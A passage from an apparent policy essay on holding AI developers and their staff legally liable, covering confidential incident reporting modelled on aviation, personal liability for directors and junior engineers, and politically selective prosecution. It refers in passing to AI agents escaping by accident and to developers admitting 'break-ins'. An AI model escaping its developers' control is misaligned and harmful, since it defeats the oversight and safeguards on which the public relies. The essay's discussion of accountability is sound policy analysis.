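Aviation deals with this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington and killed 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator normally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations that they report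 within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar scheme for AI could protect staff who promptly report that an agent has escaped by accident and harmed nobody, while keeping prison for those who lie or destroy logs. Reports would be harder to keep confidential than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so readers might guess which company a report described. Confidentiality would also weaken the deterrent effect that Johnson found in publicity. Officials could limit that loss by naming companies after serious incidents and keeping only near misses anonymous.

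### Cautious managers, defensive managers and junior staff

Personal liability may drive away the people a dangerous company most needs. A 2013 Indian law made independent directors, who sit on a board but do not run the business, personally liable for some corporate wrongdoing. Their yearly turnover rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, according to *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021). Experts were more likely to leave, but so were directors with poor attendance, and those who stayed came to more meetings. Turnover among the companies' executives, whom the change did not affect, did not rise significantly.

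When the British rules took effect, some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their importance, according to legal and compliance experts cited in Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Eight years later, most of the people Hickman and Brener interviewed thought the rules had made little difference to recruitment. The Indian evidence is more worrying for AI developers that rely on outside directors to restrain their managers. Legislators could reduce that risk by punishing only people who had the power to stop a dangerous test and knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that it was unsafe.

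Fear of penalties can also lead managers to produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who consulted lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes similar paperwork at Korean building sites. Supporters of strict AI laws may welcome it if such caution slows releases, since delay is part of what they want. But signed risk assessments will not stop an AI agent from escaping, so regulators would have to test the safeguards themselves.

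Junior employees have reason to worry too. An engineer who warns her manager in writing creates evidence that she knew of the danger, and she usually has less money for lawyers than the manager. Naming a responsible executive in advance makes it harder to shift the blame to junior employees later, unless the company names a safety officer who has no power to stop a release. Protecting employees who raise concerns would make their warnings more likely to reach the people in charge.

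### Politically selective prosecution

Officials can misuse a penalty as severe as dissolution without winning in court, because the threat alone may persuade a company to do what they want. Baker does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI, and puts his hopes in state prosecutors and private lawsuits. He predicts, without offering evidence, that after a major incident the Justice Department would prosecute mainly to get a payoff for dropping the case.

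State officials also have political interests. Letitia James called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for attorney general, and later sued to dissolve it. The NRA claimed she was punishing it for its opinions, but Justice Cohen rejected that claim because her allegations were serious enough to justify an investigation. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one have both sued OpenAI, which makes it harder to dismiss those cases as the work of one party.

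Federal courts offer defendants little protection against selective prosecution. A defendant has to show that prosecutors did not charge others in a similar position and acted for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or protected speech. AI developers might have comparisons to draw on, because several have admitted similar break-ins. If the Justice Department charged only Anthropic, the company could cite OpenAI's intrusion as a comparison and its own dispute with the president over military uses as evidence of motive. It would still have to prove that motive, and prosecutors could answer that the two companies took different precautions.

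Selective prosecution also weakens deterrence. The probability of punishment is supposed to rise when a company behaves dangerously. If executives think that probability depends mainly on their relations with the government, they have more reason to spend money on lobbying than on safety tests, and the possibility of a presidential pardon strengthens that incentive. Legislators could limit officials' discretion by defining violations precisely and requiring prosecutors to publish their reasons for declining a case.
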